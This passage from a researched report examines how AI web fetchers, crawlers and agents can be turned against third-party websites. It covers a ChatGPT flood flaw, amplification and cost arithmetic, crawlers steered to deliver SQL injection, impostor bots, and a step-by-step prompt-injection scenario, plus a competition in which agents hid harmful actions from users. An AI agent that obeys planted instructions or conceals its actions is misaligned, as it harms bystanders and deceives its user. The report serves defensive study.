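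Flesch published a short demonstration that sent one message with 50 web addresses, all on the same website. He reported that the website's log would show many connection attempts within the same second. The four log lines he included show two pages requested twice each, from a total of three network addresses. All four lines name OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher, ChatGPT-User, although nobody had asked ChatGPT anything.

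The larger figures came from the press. Claburn, who covered the flaw for The Register, wrote that one call could produce 20 to 5,000 or more requests. Dataconomy's *Can ChatGPT be used for DDoS attacks?* (2025), which relied on that report, described up to 5,000 requests per second. The advisory contains no test at that scale and says only that a message could hold many thousands of addresses.

A rough calculation shows what the upper figure would mean. Suppose each address on the list takes up 60 bytes and each request that reaches the victim takes up 600, and ignore the rest of the message:

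data the attacker sends = 5,000 × 60 = 300,000 bytes

data the victim receives = 5,000 × 600 = 3,000,000 bytes

The bandwidth amplification factor would be 10, below the average for an open DNS server, but the request amplification factor would be 5,000. To repeat the call every second, an attacker would need to upload 2.4 megabits per second, which a home connection can do. It is unknown whether OpenAI's servers would have kept up with such calls or begun to refuse them.

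Flesch showed that one message from a stranger led to many simultaneous requests, but not that the requests could take a real website offline, and there is no report of anyone using the flaw to do that. Fifty requests at once would trouble few websites. Partridge's received up to 35 a second without difficulty. Five thousand could overwhelm a small site, since the participant in the Mastodon discussion estimated that a typical cheap server accepts between 500 and 4,000 connections before it starts to drop them. Claburn thought the flood might or might not bring down a given site.

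Flesch rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws. The score partly reflects how easy the attack was, which he demonstrated, but it also assumes a high impact on the availability of the victim's site, which he did not test.

### Nine attempts to report it

Before publishing, Flesch tried to reach someone who could fix the flaw. His advisory lists nine kinds of attempt, five of them at OpenAI. He got no response to a report on Bugcrowd, the platform OpenAI used for security reports, or to messages he sent employees through the company's public code repositories. The mailbox that OpenAI's website listed for such reports was no longer in use. The privacy office and customer support replied by referring him to an FAQ page, in emails that Flesch believed an AI had written.

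Neither Microsoft's security team nor its network engineers answered his emails. When he submitted a report through an online form, he got the reply "case closed", which he also attributed to an AI. Finally he tried Cloudflare, because traffic to the ChatGPT website passes through its servers. Cloudflare took reports through another platform, HackerOne, whose staff classed his as merely informative and refused to pass it on.

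Flesch found the flaw in January and published the advisory on the 10th, so OpenAI had at most ten days to respond. Pellegrino and colleagues, by contrast, gave unresponsive developers more than a month before contacting them again. For days after the advisory came out, anyone who read it had a working demonstration of a flaw that was still open.

News outlets then picked up the story, and the flaw was soon fixed. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) reports that the problem was gone, citing a 21 January comment on GitHub, where Flesch had posted his advisory. CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports that OpenAI had switched off the interface and that Flesch's demonstration no longer worked, citing an update from him. By his account, the companies had ignored or dismissed him until journalists wrote about the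 flaw. According to BeyondMachines, neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had publicly acknowledged the flaw.

### What the cases have in common

Four conditions recur in these cases, though not every case met all four: an outsider picks the target, one call causes many fetches, nobody counts requests per target, and the victim cannot trace the requester.

| Case | Who could pick the target | Requests caused by one call | Limit per target | Requester visible to the victim |
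|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress pingbacks | anyone | about 1 | none across blogs | only after the 2014 change |
| Google spreadsheets | any user | 1,000 in the published example | none reported | no |
| Facebook Notes | any user | more than 1,000 per note | none reported | no |
| Mastodon previews | any user | 1,147 in Partridge's test | none across servers | servers yes, author of the post no |
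| ChatGPT crawler | anyone, without an account | 50 in the demonstration | none | no |

The hardest condition to remove is that an outsider can choose the target, because these services usually exist to fetch addresses that someone else supplies. OpenAI could switch off one interface, but it could not stop ChatGPT from opening links without removing a feature its users wanted.

The pingback attacks succeeded without multiplying requests. Their volume came from the number of blogs, and the attacker had to contact all of them. Multiplying requests saves that effort. With Facebook or OpenAI, a few messages to one company could replace contacting all those blogs.

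The same trick worked against both Google and Facebook. Their software compared full addresses, so an attacker could get it to fetch from one website repeatedly by inventing a new address each time. Security Affairs' *Out-of-band resource load in Google allows attacker to launch a DDoS attack* describes another researcher, Luka Sikic, who got around Google's stored copies and drew more than 700 megabits per second with 10,000 requests. Either company could have exposed the trick by counting the requests it sent to each website. No one can make that count on Mastodon, because each server has a record of only the one or two requests it sends.

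Whether a victim can trace the requester depends on what the operator passes on. In April 2014, Marc Gaffan, a co-founder of the security company Incapsula, suggested to Seebacher that services like Facebook's should name the requester in each fetch, much as WordPress had just begun to do. Judging by the log lines in Flesch's advisory, OpenAI's fetcher did not do this in 2025. A victim would have had to ask OpenAI who had sent the list, and because the interface required no login, OpenAI might have had only a network address to give.

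## How many requests do today's AI services send for one question?

OpenAI switched off the interface that Flesch had found, but AI assistants still fetch pages from other people's websites when a question calls for it. An attacker can trigger these fetches without finding any flaw, so the number of fetches per question matters. In recent studies, Chen and colleagues typically counted between one and six, depending on the company, while Sayyid-Ali, Khan and Bhatti (2026) counted 10 to 40 in *Are LLM Web Search Engines Sustainable?*.

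### Questions about a single page

Chen and colleagues ran their tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They set up two websites with the same content, one behind Cloudflare and one connected directly to the internet, to see whether Cloudflare affected the results. They asked AI services about pages on these sites and read the server logs. The main tests used the interfaces that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the Grok assistant, sell to software developers. The researchers also tested ten consumer apps. They left Google's developer interface out of the request counts because its fetching tool didn't work reliably on their sites.

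A typical test page was 2 kilobytes long and contained codes that nobody could guess. Each question gave the page's address and asked for one of the codes, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. The researchers also tagged each address with the service they had asked, so they could trace requests to that service even if its fetcher didn't identify itself. xAI's fetcher posed as an ordinary browser and used 7,774 different network addresses, compared with 235 for OpenAI's and 47 for Anthropic's.

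| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for one question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests for one question when the site returns a server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Redirects followed when the site redirects endlessly | 1 | 9 | 57–77 |

For a working page, OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers have a request amplification factor of one, about the same as a WordPress pingback. xAI's factor is six, and its requests overlap in time, so it isn't simply retrying after a failure. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers may put less load on the bakery's site than a human visitor would, because a browser also requests a page's pictures, scripts and other files. None of the three fetchers requested a script file that one of the test pages needed.

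The second row of the table matters because an overloaded server often returns errors. OpenAI's fetcher sent one request when the site worked normally, but three to eight when it returned errors (an appendix to the paper gives three or four for the same test). An attack through this fetcher would therefore grow stronger as the site began to fail. Anthropic's fetcher stopped after one request. xAI's sent about as many as usual, but it sent up to 28 for a single question when the server cut off its reply partway.

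A struggling server can add a Retry-After header to its reply to tell the client how long to wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues set the wait to ten seconds, and none of the three services waited that long and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after a "temporarily unavailable" error and didn't retry after a "too many requests" error. Anthropic's didn't retry after either error, which reduces the load on the server at least as much as waiting would. xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

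In the last test, the site answered every request by redirecting the fetcher to another of its own addresses. The counts in the table leave out the initial request, so the site received two requests from OpenAI and ten from Anthropic. An attacker couldn't normally rely on this, because a properly working website doesn't redirect visitors endlessly. Still, one question can make xAI send dozens of requests to one site before it stops.

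### Questions that need a search

The man with the cake recipe gave his assistant a link, but if he had asked for the best cake recipe without eggs, the assistant would have had to search and might have read several pages. Sayyid-Ali and colleagues studied such questions using ChatGPT and Claude, and Chen and colleagues summarise the result as 10 to 40 fetches per question.

The two studies' results differ mainly because the services were given different tasks. Chen and colleagues gave each service one address and asked for something on that page, so the service did not need to look elsewhere. Sayyid-Ali and colleagues let the services search and choose what to read.

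Chen and colleagues cite the higher figure as evidence that AI services multiply the requests a website receives. The figure supports this only if the fetches go to the same website. If an assistant fetches one page from each of 40 websites, each website receives one request, which doesn't help an attacker take the bakery's website offline.

Ordinary searches seem to be spread across many sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. When ChatGPT searched the web, it ran about three searches per question and received 43 addresses on average. Grok received 41, Claude 17 and DeepSeek 14. Ten domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's, but the most prominent of these were Reddit and YouTube, and the extra traffic would be negligible for either.

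These are search results, which a service can use without contacting the website. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a study by a search-optimisation agency, covers more than 1,200 ChatGPT answers captured in July 2026. The free version retrieved a median of 11 pages from 8 domains, and the paid version, in its slower "thinking" mode, retrieved 100 pages from 28 domains. For nearly all of these pages, ChatGPT received only a title, an address and about 200 characters of text from OpenAI's own index or a search engine. The free version never opened a page, and the paid version did so in about one conversation in six. Across the whole study, ChatGPT opened 760 of the 58,000 addresses it retrieved, or 1.3%.

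This is hard to reconcile with 10 to 40 fetches per question. OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT searches, or the two studies may have counted different things. RESONEO also relied largely on data that ChatGPT sends to the user's browser, which may not show every request OpenAI's servers make. Until someone repeats both measurements at the same time, 40 is better treated as a high value than as a typical one.

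Even a real fetch doesn't always return a page. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) points out that Sayyid-Ali and colleagues measured how much the services fetch, not what they get back. When Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program in October 2026, the websites refused 21.5% of the requests. Refusing a request usually takes a server much less work than sending the page.

An AI service may fetch many more pages than it lists as sources under its answer. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2025) reports, drawing on Sayyid-Ali and colleagues, that GPT-5 Thinking, one of ChatGPT's models, cited about one page for every five it accessed.

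Instead of asking about cake recipes in general, an attacker could name the bakery's website and ask something that requires reading many of its pages, such as a comparison of every cake it sells. None of these studies measured how many requests the bakery would then receive, which is the number that matters most for an attack.

### How many bytes one question can move

Chen and colleagues also tested larger pages, up to 2 megabytes. All three fetchers requested the whole page every time, although the servers could have sent just part of it. xAI used only the first half megabyte.

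Suppose an attacker sends xAI a short question about a 2-megabyte page on the victim's site. The question takes up 2,000 bytes in all, and xAI's fetcher sends its usual six requests of 600 bytes each.

data the victim sends = 6 × 2,000,000 = 12,000,000 bytes

data the victim sends ÷ data the attacker sends = 12,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 6,000

bandwidth amplification factor = (6 × 600) ÷ 2,000 = 1.8

The ratio of 6,000 isn't comparable to the 4,670 that Rossow measured for the time servers with the highest amplification, because Rossow counted only the data that arrives at the victim. By that measure, the fetcher's factor is 1.8, lower than the average for any protocol in Rossow's study. An attack using the fetcher would strain the bakery's server and outgoing connection, not its incoming connection.

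A one-gigabit connection carries 125 million bytes per second, so filling the outgoing side would take

125,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 ≈ 10 questions per second

That estimate assumes the victim has a 2-megabyte page, but the median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes. At that size, the victim would send 474 times as much data as the attacker, and the attacker would need about 130 questions per second. A site that builds each page from a database might fail much sooner.

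Sending ten questions a second takes very little bandwidth but may cost a lot. AI companies charge developers by the token, a short piece of text, and count the fetched page as well as the question. Figures from Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate for Anthropic. One of their calls used about 2 million tokens and cost about $4. At the same rate, a question about a 2-megabyte page, which used about 760,000 tokens, would cost about $1.50. Anthropic's fetcher requests the page only once per question, so filling the connection would take about 62 questions per second. That would cost roughly $95 a second, or $340,000 an hour.

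Booters sell floods for far less than that. An attacker could lower the bill by using Anthropic's option to limit how much of a page the model reads, which the researchers didn't use in these tests. An attack through OpenAI's or xAI's services would also be cheaper, because their token counts stopped rising beyond a certain page size. An attacker who gets other people's assistants to ask the questions would pay nothing.

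### How stored copies reduce the load

The longer a service keeps its shared copy of a page, the less often it has to fetch that page. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI answered from its copy for about 30 minutes before fetching the page again. xAI kept copies for a day or more, and Anthropic for over three days.

RESONEO used a different method to confirm that ChatGPT reuses its copy of a page for different users. It set up a test page with a random code that changed at every visit, then asked ChatGPT about the page from one account. Twenty-two minutes later, it asked about the same page from a second account in another country. ChatGPT gave the same code, and the server logged no new request. So if a thousand people asked ChatGPT about the bakery's recipe within an hour, the bakery might receive only two or three requests.

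The services also cache errors. In one test, Chen and colleagues let a page return an error, repaired it and asked again. OpenAI sent no new request for about 25 minutes, and Anthropic sent none during the test, which lasted up to 11 hours. This reduces the load on an overloaded page, but the service may keep telling users that the page is broken after it has recovered.

The protection covers only repeated questions about the same address. All three services treated an address with an extra item at the end as a new page and fetched it again. Thapa had exploited the same weakness in Facebook's stored pictures in 2014. Operators can't safely ignore all such additions, because many websites use them to decide which page to send, and some use them to show each customer a personal page. If a service treated two such addresses as one, it might show one customer's page to another. Anthropic's fetcher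 ignores several tags that marketers add to links but fetches the page again for other additions. An attacker may not need altered addresses if the site has thousands of real pages to ask about.

Some services offer less protection or none. The DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI apps and Google's developer interface fetched the test page again for every question. According to Google's documentation, its tool uses a stored copy if the page is already in Google's index, but the researchers' pages were new and not in the index.

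Website owners can also remove the protection by accident if they mark a page "no-store", which tells other systems not to keep a copy. OpenAI and xAI ignored this instruction, as Anthropic did at first. From 17 October 2026, Anthropic obeyed it on the researchers' sites and fetched such pages again for every question. An owner who uses the setting to keep answers up to date may therefore receive more requests from Anthropic.

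### The load that websites already carry

AI traffic strains some websites even without an attacker. According to Wikimedia's figures, as Chen and colleagues report them, AI bots account for roughly 35% of page views but more than 65% of the requests that take the most resources to answer. If both shares describe the same traffic, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need one of these expensive requests:

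(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

An experiment by Yazhuo Zhang and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also cite, provides similar evidence. Zhang's team sent AI traffic through Varnish, a program that stores copies of a website's pages to reduce the load on the main server. The share of requests that Varnish couldn't answer from its copies doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of the requests, and tripled when it made up all of them.

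A small site can struggle with far less traffic than Wikimedia receives. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP* (Hoetzlein, 2025) examines the logs of the Community Science Institute, a water-testing organisation in Ithaca, New York. Its website received about 150,000 page requests in 20 days, an average of one every 11.5 seconds, and the traffic slowed it down for human visitors. The requests probably came in bursts, so the average understates the load at busy times.

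Hoetzlein estimates that AI crawlers sent 80–95% of this traffic. The evidence is indirect. The requests were for data about New York State but came from all over the world, and many arrived at regular intervals, day and night. Other automated programs can produce the same pattern, so the AI crawlers' share may be lower.

The most recent figures on total traffic come from companies that sell bot protection or deliver web pages for their customers. These companies have a commercial interest in the subject and see only their own customers' traffic. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that one of them, DataDome, counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI programs in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second. Two of Meta's crawlers sent almost half of them. Requests from AI-driven browsers rose from 12.5 million in August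 to 58.2 million in September, still less than 1% of the quarter's average monthly requests from AI programs.

Most of this traffic therefore comes from crawlers that follow their operators' schedules and that an outsider can't easily direct at a chosen site. Chen and colleagues report a similar split in mid-2025 at Fastly, a company that delivers web pages, where user-triggered fetchers made up about a fifth of AI bot traffic. An attacker would mostly be using these fetchers, but their traffic is growing fast and would add to the load on websites that crawlers have already slowed down.

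### The total an attacker could reach

Requests per question are only one part of the calculation. The load on a victim also depends on how many questions an attacker can ask:

requests per second at the victim = questions per second × requests per question × share of requests that go to the victim × share of questions that stored copies can't answer

For a question about a single address, Chen and colleagues give the second term, and the third is one because every request goes to the same site. An attacker can keep the last term close to one by asking about a different page each time. The number of questions per second is unknown, because it depends on how many accounts the attacker has, how many questions each may ask and whether the operator limits the requests it sends to any one website. Limits on accounts vary widely. Google's free tier allowed the researchers only 20 requests a day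 to one of its models, while paying customers of any of these companies can presumably send many more.

The missing number matters because a service's capacity to send can affect the size of an attack more than its amplification factor does. Forster's telephone systems had a large factor but could send only slowly. AI services may be the opposite, with a small factor and an enormous capacity to send.

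No public study appears to have measured how much traffic an attacker could draw from these services in total. Chen and colleagues stayed within the companies' published rate limits, spent about $400 and describe their work as a study of behaviour, not security. Research on deliberate overuse has mostly focused on other questions. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), for example, describes an attack that makes an agent call its tools many more times than a task requires while still completing the task, and treats the extra calls as a burden on whoever runs the agent. If one of those tools fetched web pages, the calls could also burden a website, but that would have to be measured separately at the website.

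Such a test would be simple to design. A researcher could build a test website, ask an AI service a steadily rising number of questions about it, and record when the requests to the site stopped increasing. A full-scale test would need the consent of the service's operator because it would also put a heavy load on the operator's systems. The operator could get much of the answer from its own records by looking up the most requests its fetchers have ever sent to one website in a minute.

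## Can an attacker hide behind a trusted AI crawler?

An attacker who wants to break into a website, not overload it, may need only one request that gets past the site's filters. A request from a company the site trusts is more likely to get through. Some attackers get such a company's crawler to send the request for them, and many more send it themselves under the crawler's name.

### Why websites admit known crawlers

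Many websites have a firewall that inspects requests and refuses suspicious ones. Owners often exempt search crawlers, because a site that blocks Google's crawler, Googlebot, may disappear from Google's results. *Abusing Googlebot Services to Deliver Crypto Mining Malware*, by the network security company F5, notes that Google tells owners to make sure they aren't blocking Googlebot. Many security vendors therefore let its requests through, in some cases without inspecting their contents.

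AI companies ask for similar treatment. OpenAI recommends that sites allow requests from its search crawler's published addresses if they want to appear in ChatGPT's search results. Meta asks site owners to put its link-preview crawler on their allow list, by name or by network address, and notes that the address is more secure. Some owners leave the choice to Cloudflare, which keeps a list of verified bots. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from that list for disguising some of its crawlers, as *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* explains.

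Owners also worry that they will lose customers if they block genuine AI assistants. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that this was the main fear of 40% of the 300 leaders of US financial services companies surveyed.

### Links that carry an attack

A web address can contain data for the site's software to process. Suppose the bakery's website shows its twelfth recipe at an address that ends in 12. The software takes the number from the address and puts it into a database command that looks up the recipe. If the software doesn't check that the text is a number, an attacker can write a command there instead, and the database may run it. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to communicate with databases. The whole attack fits in the link, so any person or program that opens the link delivers the attack.

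Michal Zalewski, a security researcher, tried this on search engines with a short web page whose links contained mock attacks (*Against the System*, 2001). Within weeks, crawlers from AltaVista, Lycos and dozens of other services had found the page, and they later sent the mock attacks to the server named in the links. Some crawlers skipped links to scripts or unusual ports, but most of the powerful ones did not.

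In November 2013 the security company Sucuri saw Google's crawler deliver real attacks. *Google Bot activity abused doing SQL Injection Attacks* (Paganini, 2013) reports that Sucuri's systems had begun blocking Google's addresses because requests from them contained database commands aimed at a client's website. A lookup confirmed that the requests came from the genuine Googlebot, which had found links containing the commands on another website and followed them to the client's site. The owner of that other website could claim not to have known what the links did.

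According to Dark Reading's *Finding SQL Injection Attacks In Unexpected Quarters*, Daniel Cid of Sucuri said that the method helps attackers cover their tracks and avoid detection by a firewall. In this case it only covered the attacker's tracks, since the log line that Paganini reproduces shows that the website refused the request. Outsiders could steer Microsoft's Bing crawler as well as Google's, since Ullrich's *Vulnerability Scans via Search Engines (Request for Logs)* describes a similar database probe that came from one of the Bing crawler's addresses.

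F5 repeated Zalewski's experiment on Googlebot in 2018. It put a link containing an attack on one of its servers, asked Google to crawl that server, and saw Googlebot deliver the attack to a second server. F5 had investigated because it received attacks from two genuine Googlebot addresses. Those attacks belonged to CroniX, a criminal campaign that installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's servers. CroniX was exploiting a new flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites, and the entire attack fit in a link.

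F5 also noted that an attacker controls only the link and no other part of the request, can't choose when Googlebot will follow it, and never sees the reply, which goes to Google. F5 concluded that the method is useless for exploring a target, and also for flooding one, since Googlebot limits its own request rate. Google acknowledged a bug and passed the report to the team that would decide whether to fix it.

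A user-triggered fetcher removes two of these obstacles. It opens the link as soon as the user asks, and the assistant's answer may reveal what the website sent back. An attacker could then use the fetcher to explore a target as well as attack it.

### DataDome's four cases

The best-known evidence that attackers are using AI companies' programs this way is DataDome's *Double Agents* (2026), which describes four incidents on websites the company observed.

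| Program named in the request | Target | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity-User, Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher | an electronics shop | a test script in the colour setting of a product page |
| Meta-ExternalAgent, a crawler | a tourism website | a test script inside a link addressed to a guestbook form |
| GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data | a financial news site | a command telling the database to wait 15 seconds |
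| Comet, Perplexity's browser | a financial services company | repeated sign-up requests, one every 6 to 8 seconds |

The two scripts test for cross-site scripting, a flaw in which a website copies text from a link into its page and visitors' browsers run that text as code. The database command tests for SQL injection, and if the reply comes 15 seconds late, the database ran it. DataDome thinks the sign-ups were meant to create fake accounts for later use.

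For the first three incidents, DataDome lists network addresses that it attributes to the operators, which is good evidence that the operators' machines sent the requests. The rest of its account is weaker because it infers how the attackers worked, with words such as "likely" and "perhaps", and doesn't report that any of the attacks succeeded. It calls the abuse systematic but describes one incident per program. DataDome sells protection against bots, and the article ends by offering readers a free scan of their websites.

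Its explanation fits the Perplexity case best. DataDome suggests that someone asked Perplexity to summarise the link, and Cloudflare's *Bot reference* classifies Perplexity-User as an AI assistant, a program that acts on such requests. But such a script does its damage in the browser of a person who opens the link. Sending it through Perplexity could at most have shown the attacker whether the shop's website was vulnerable.

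In the Meta case, DataDome assumes the attacker shared a link on social media so that Meta would fetch a preview. According to Meta's documentation, a different program, FacebookExternalHit, fetches those previews. Meta-ExternalAgent collects pages for AI training and indexing, so it more likely found the link on a page it was crawling.

The same objection applies to GPTBot, since OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User instead when a user's question calls for a page. A planted link is a better explanation than a prompt, but the 15-second command would be an odd attack to plant, because its author needed to time the reply and someone who plants a link for GPTBot cannot do that.

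Perhaps nobody aimed GPTBot at the news site. Security tutorials and public server logs can contain links that carry attacks, and a crawler that follows every link will follow those too. Zalewski raised this possibility in 2001, remarking that a bot won't read the warning printed beside an example. GPTBot does request strange addresses. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks through decoy servers, saw requests containing what looked like a placeholder that a program had failed to fill in, and almost all of them came from OpenAI. It considered both indiscriminate crawling and misuse of ChatGPT's "actions", which let ChatGPT contact outside services, as explanations. A website owner reported in *GPTBot Crawling Malformed API Endpoints*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, that GPTBot had requested garbled addresses that never existed on the site.

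The Comet case may not involve a borrowed identity. DataDome gives no network address for the requests. Comet runs on its user's computer, so its requests would normally come from that user's connection, and the user may have been the attacker. DataDome argues that a legitimate AI browser would not press a sign-up button for minutes, but an agent stuck on a form that keeps rejecting its entries might do that.

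Sign-ups would be more worrying if they came from agents that run on an operator's machines, and those agents are now common. According to Abu-Fadel, ChatGPT's cloud browser sent 27.4 million requests to DataDome's customers in September 2026. In a sample of traffic from Muse, Meta's browsing agent, 8.9% of requests went to sensitive functions such as login pages, payment systems and account creation. Radware's *The AI Identity Dilemma* warns that websites, which used to filter bots on the assumption that good ones only read, now have to let AI agents submit forms. An attacker who steers such an agent can submit forms as well as make requests that fit in a link.

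### Steered crawlers and impostors

A program that requests a web page can give its name in a line called the user agent. The sender writes this line, so anyone can put "GPTBot", the name of OpenAI's crawler, in it. OpenAI's machines play no part in an attack that uses this impersonation, but they do send the request when an attacker steers the real GPTBot.

Impostors are much easier to find. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counted more than six million requests for passwords and other private files from senders posing as AI crawlers, and Fastly says they all came in a single day. The count doesn't show how many attackers there were, since one script can send many requests, or how many break-ins succeeded.

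GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* (2026) shows how to expose such impostors by checking their network addresses. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, found 824 addresses sending requests under six crawler names that belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The impostors had copied ClaudeBot's user agent exactly, but none of the 824 addresses appeared on the lists that the four companies publish. Over the same four weeks, thousands of visits under the name ClaudeBot did come from Anthropic's published addresses, and none included a request for a password file.

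Visits under one of the six names could be identified as fake even without the lists. Site owners put Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of AI training, but no Google crawler identifies itself by that name. GreyNoise recorded 263,849 visits under it.

The comparison works because an impostor who copies a crawler's name can't easily copy its address. A web request with a forged sender address would normally fail at the TCP handshake. An owner can also look up the address in the domain name system to find the domain name it belongs to. Ullrich (2013), in *When Google isn't Google*, explains that a genuine Googlebot address leads to a domain name ending in googlebot.com. The owner should then look up that domain name to check that it leads back to the same address.

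An address that belongs to a well-known company doesn't prove that a request came from that company's crawler. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six machines that posed as AI crawlers, rotating through as many as 473 names in one run, and took more than 50 sets of decoy passwords from servers set up to attract thieves. In two of the thefts, the thief tried the stolen passwords within ten seconds. All six machines were in Google's cloud, where anyone can rent a machine. Their addresses therefore belonged to Google, but not to any of its crawlers or to xAI's GrokBot, one of the names they used.

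Owners have to keep their copies of the lists up to date. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) reports that Apple added 4,656 addresses to its crawler's list in one update in August 2026. Anyone still using the old list was missing two thirds of the addresses and might have treated Apple's real crawler as an impostor.

It is unclear how many websites check whether a visitor is the AI assistant it claims to be. PPC Land cites a test in which DataDome visited 698,214 websites under the name of an AI assistant, and 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged the visit. Many of those websites would have admitted a visitor with any name or none, so the test doesn't show how many trust the assistant's name. In the survey Abu-Fadel reports, 95% of the financial companies' leaders were confident they could tell real assistants from impostors, but only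 45% said they had detected and stopped impostors in real time.

None of these checks detects an attacker steering a genuine crawler. The crawler that attacked Sucuri's client in 2013 had Googlebot's name and address because it was Googlebot. Cryptographic signatures, which some operators have begun to attach to their agents' requests, would have the same limit, since they prove which company sent a request but don't identify an attacker who induced it.

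This also makes it hard to say whether impostors or steered crawlers are the bigger problem. Researchers can count impostors automatically by comparing addresses. To find a steered crawler, someone has to check what a trusted visitor requested, which doesn't happen on sites that exempt trusted visitors from inspection. The few documented cases of steering are therefore a poor guide to how often it happens.

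### What the victim loses

Suppose the bakery's owner sees in the log that an attack came from Perplexity's fetcher. The log contains Perplexity's IP address, not the attacker's, so the owner can't recognise the same person coming back through another service and can't give the attacker's address to the police.

Blocking the sender is also harder than usual. If the owner blocks Perplexity's fetcher, customers who use Perplexity can no longer ask it about the bakery's cakes. Blocking Googlebot could remove the bakery from Google's results. F5 warns that if a website automatically blocks any address that sends an attack, someone could make Googlebot send one to push the site down the rankings. Blocking GPTBot does less harm, because OpenAI lets owners refuse it and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. The owner could also filter requests by their contents, as Sucuri's client did in 2013,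 but the filter would have to apply to trusted crawlers too.

It is also unclear who should receive a complaint. The operator sent the request but didn't write the attack, and the person who wrote it may be unknown. In *GPTBot makes over 10000 request to my website*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a website owner with a large bandwidth bill was advised to restrict the crawler in robots.txt or write to an email address. Meta's documentation lists an address for concerns about its crawlers. These channels are for complaints about crawling. Flesch tried nine times to report the ChatGPT flaw, so a report of an attack may not reach the right person quickly.

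Few attackers use their own addresses, which limits how much evidence is lost when a crawler hides the source address. The 824 addresses that GreyNoise found were spread over 795 networks, and GreyNoise doesn't name anyone behind them. A user-triggered fetcher may leave better evidence than a direct attack, because its operator's log can include the account that requested the page.

A crawler's records are less useful for identifying the attacker. The operator would need to know on which page the crawler found the link, and Zalewski noted that many crawlers of the time didn't keep that information. Even if the operator keeps it, the page may be a security tutorial or be on someone else's website that the attacker broke into.

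DataDome doesn't report asking Perplexity, Meta or OpenAI to search their records. Perplexity's records might have shown whether anyone had asked it to open the link to the electronics shop.

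## Can an attacker turn other people's agents against a third party?

A steered crawler can do little more than request a page. An agent can also send email, submit forms and run programs from its owner's accounts or computer. An attacker who wants to use other people's agents against the bakery can't log in to those accounts, but can publish text that the agents may read. Researchers have shown many times that agents sometimes obey instructions in such text, but nearly all of them measured harm to the agent's owner rather than to an outsider.

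### How planted text becomes an action

Suppose a woman asks her agent to compare birthday cakes from three local bakeries. The agent works in her browser, where she is logged in to her email. Someone with a grudge against one of the bakeries has posted a review on a site that covers all three, and part of the review is an instruction meant for AI agents. This is a prompt injection, and it works as follows:

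1. The agent opens the review page, as its task requires.
2. The software that runs the agent adds the text of the page to the model's input, which already contains the woman's request.
3. The model chooses its next step from all of this text together, so it may treat the planted instruction as part of the task.
4. The model calls a tool, such as the browser, to fill in the bakery's complaint form. The software carries out the call as it would any other.
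5. The agent goes back to the cakes and gives the woman her comparison, perhaps without mentioning the complaint.

The bakery receives a complaint from a real person's internet connection, possibly with a real email address. The attacker has not contacted the bakery or the woman. Every other agent that opens the page will read the same instruction.

TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes how a researcher took control of Anthropic's coding agent by asking it to summarise a web page. The agent was in its default mode since mid-August, which lets it choose and run its tools without asking. TNW points out that each of the agent's decisions was defensible and that nobody had approved the sequence.

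### Whose loss the studies measure

In the Claude Code case, the researcher gained control of the agent owner's computer. Most published attacks likewise harm the owner, by leaking private data, damaging files or running up a bill. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, discusses an attack by Ayush Paul that made Claude leak what it remembered about a user. Willison explains that such leaks require an agent that holds private data, reads hostile text and can send information out.

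An attacker doesn't need an agent with access to its user's private data to harm a third party. An agent without that access can't leak the user's secrets, but it could still send a bakery a false complaint. A developer who has protected users against leaks may therefore have done little to protect anyone else.

Some protections for an agent's users also help third parties. According to Willison, Claude's page fetcher opens only addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned. The rule exists to stop planted text from making Claude leak private data by putting it into a web address and opening that address. It should also make planted text less able to send the fetcher to a website of the attacker's choice. However, Paul found a way around the rule, and the rule doesn't restrict an attacker who is the user and types the address.

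### A competition to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI held with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents running on 13 models.

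In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, and the participant wrote part of something the agent would read. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant's text had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer hid that action from the user.

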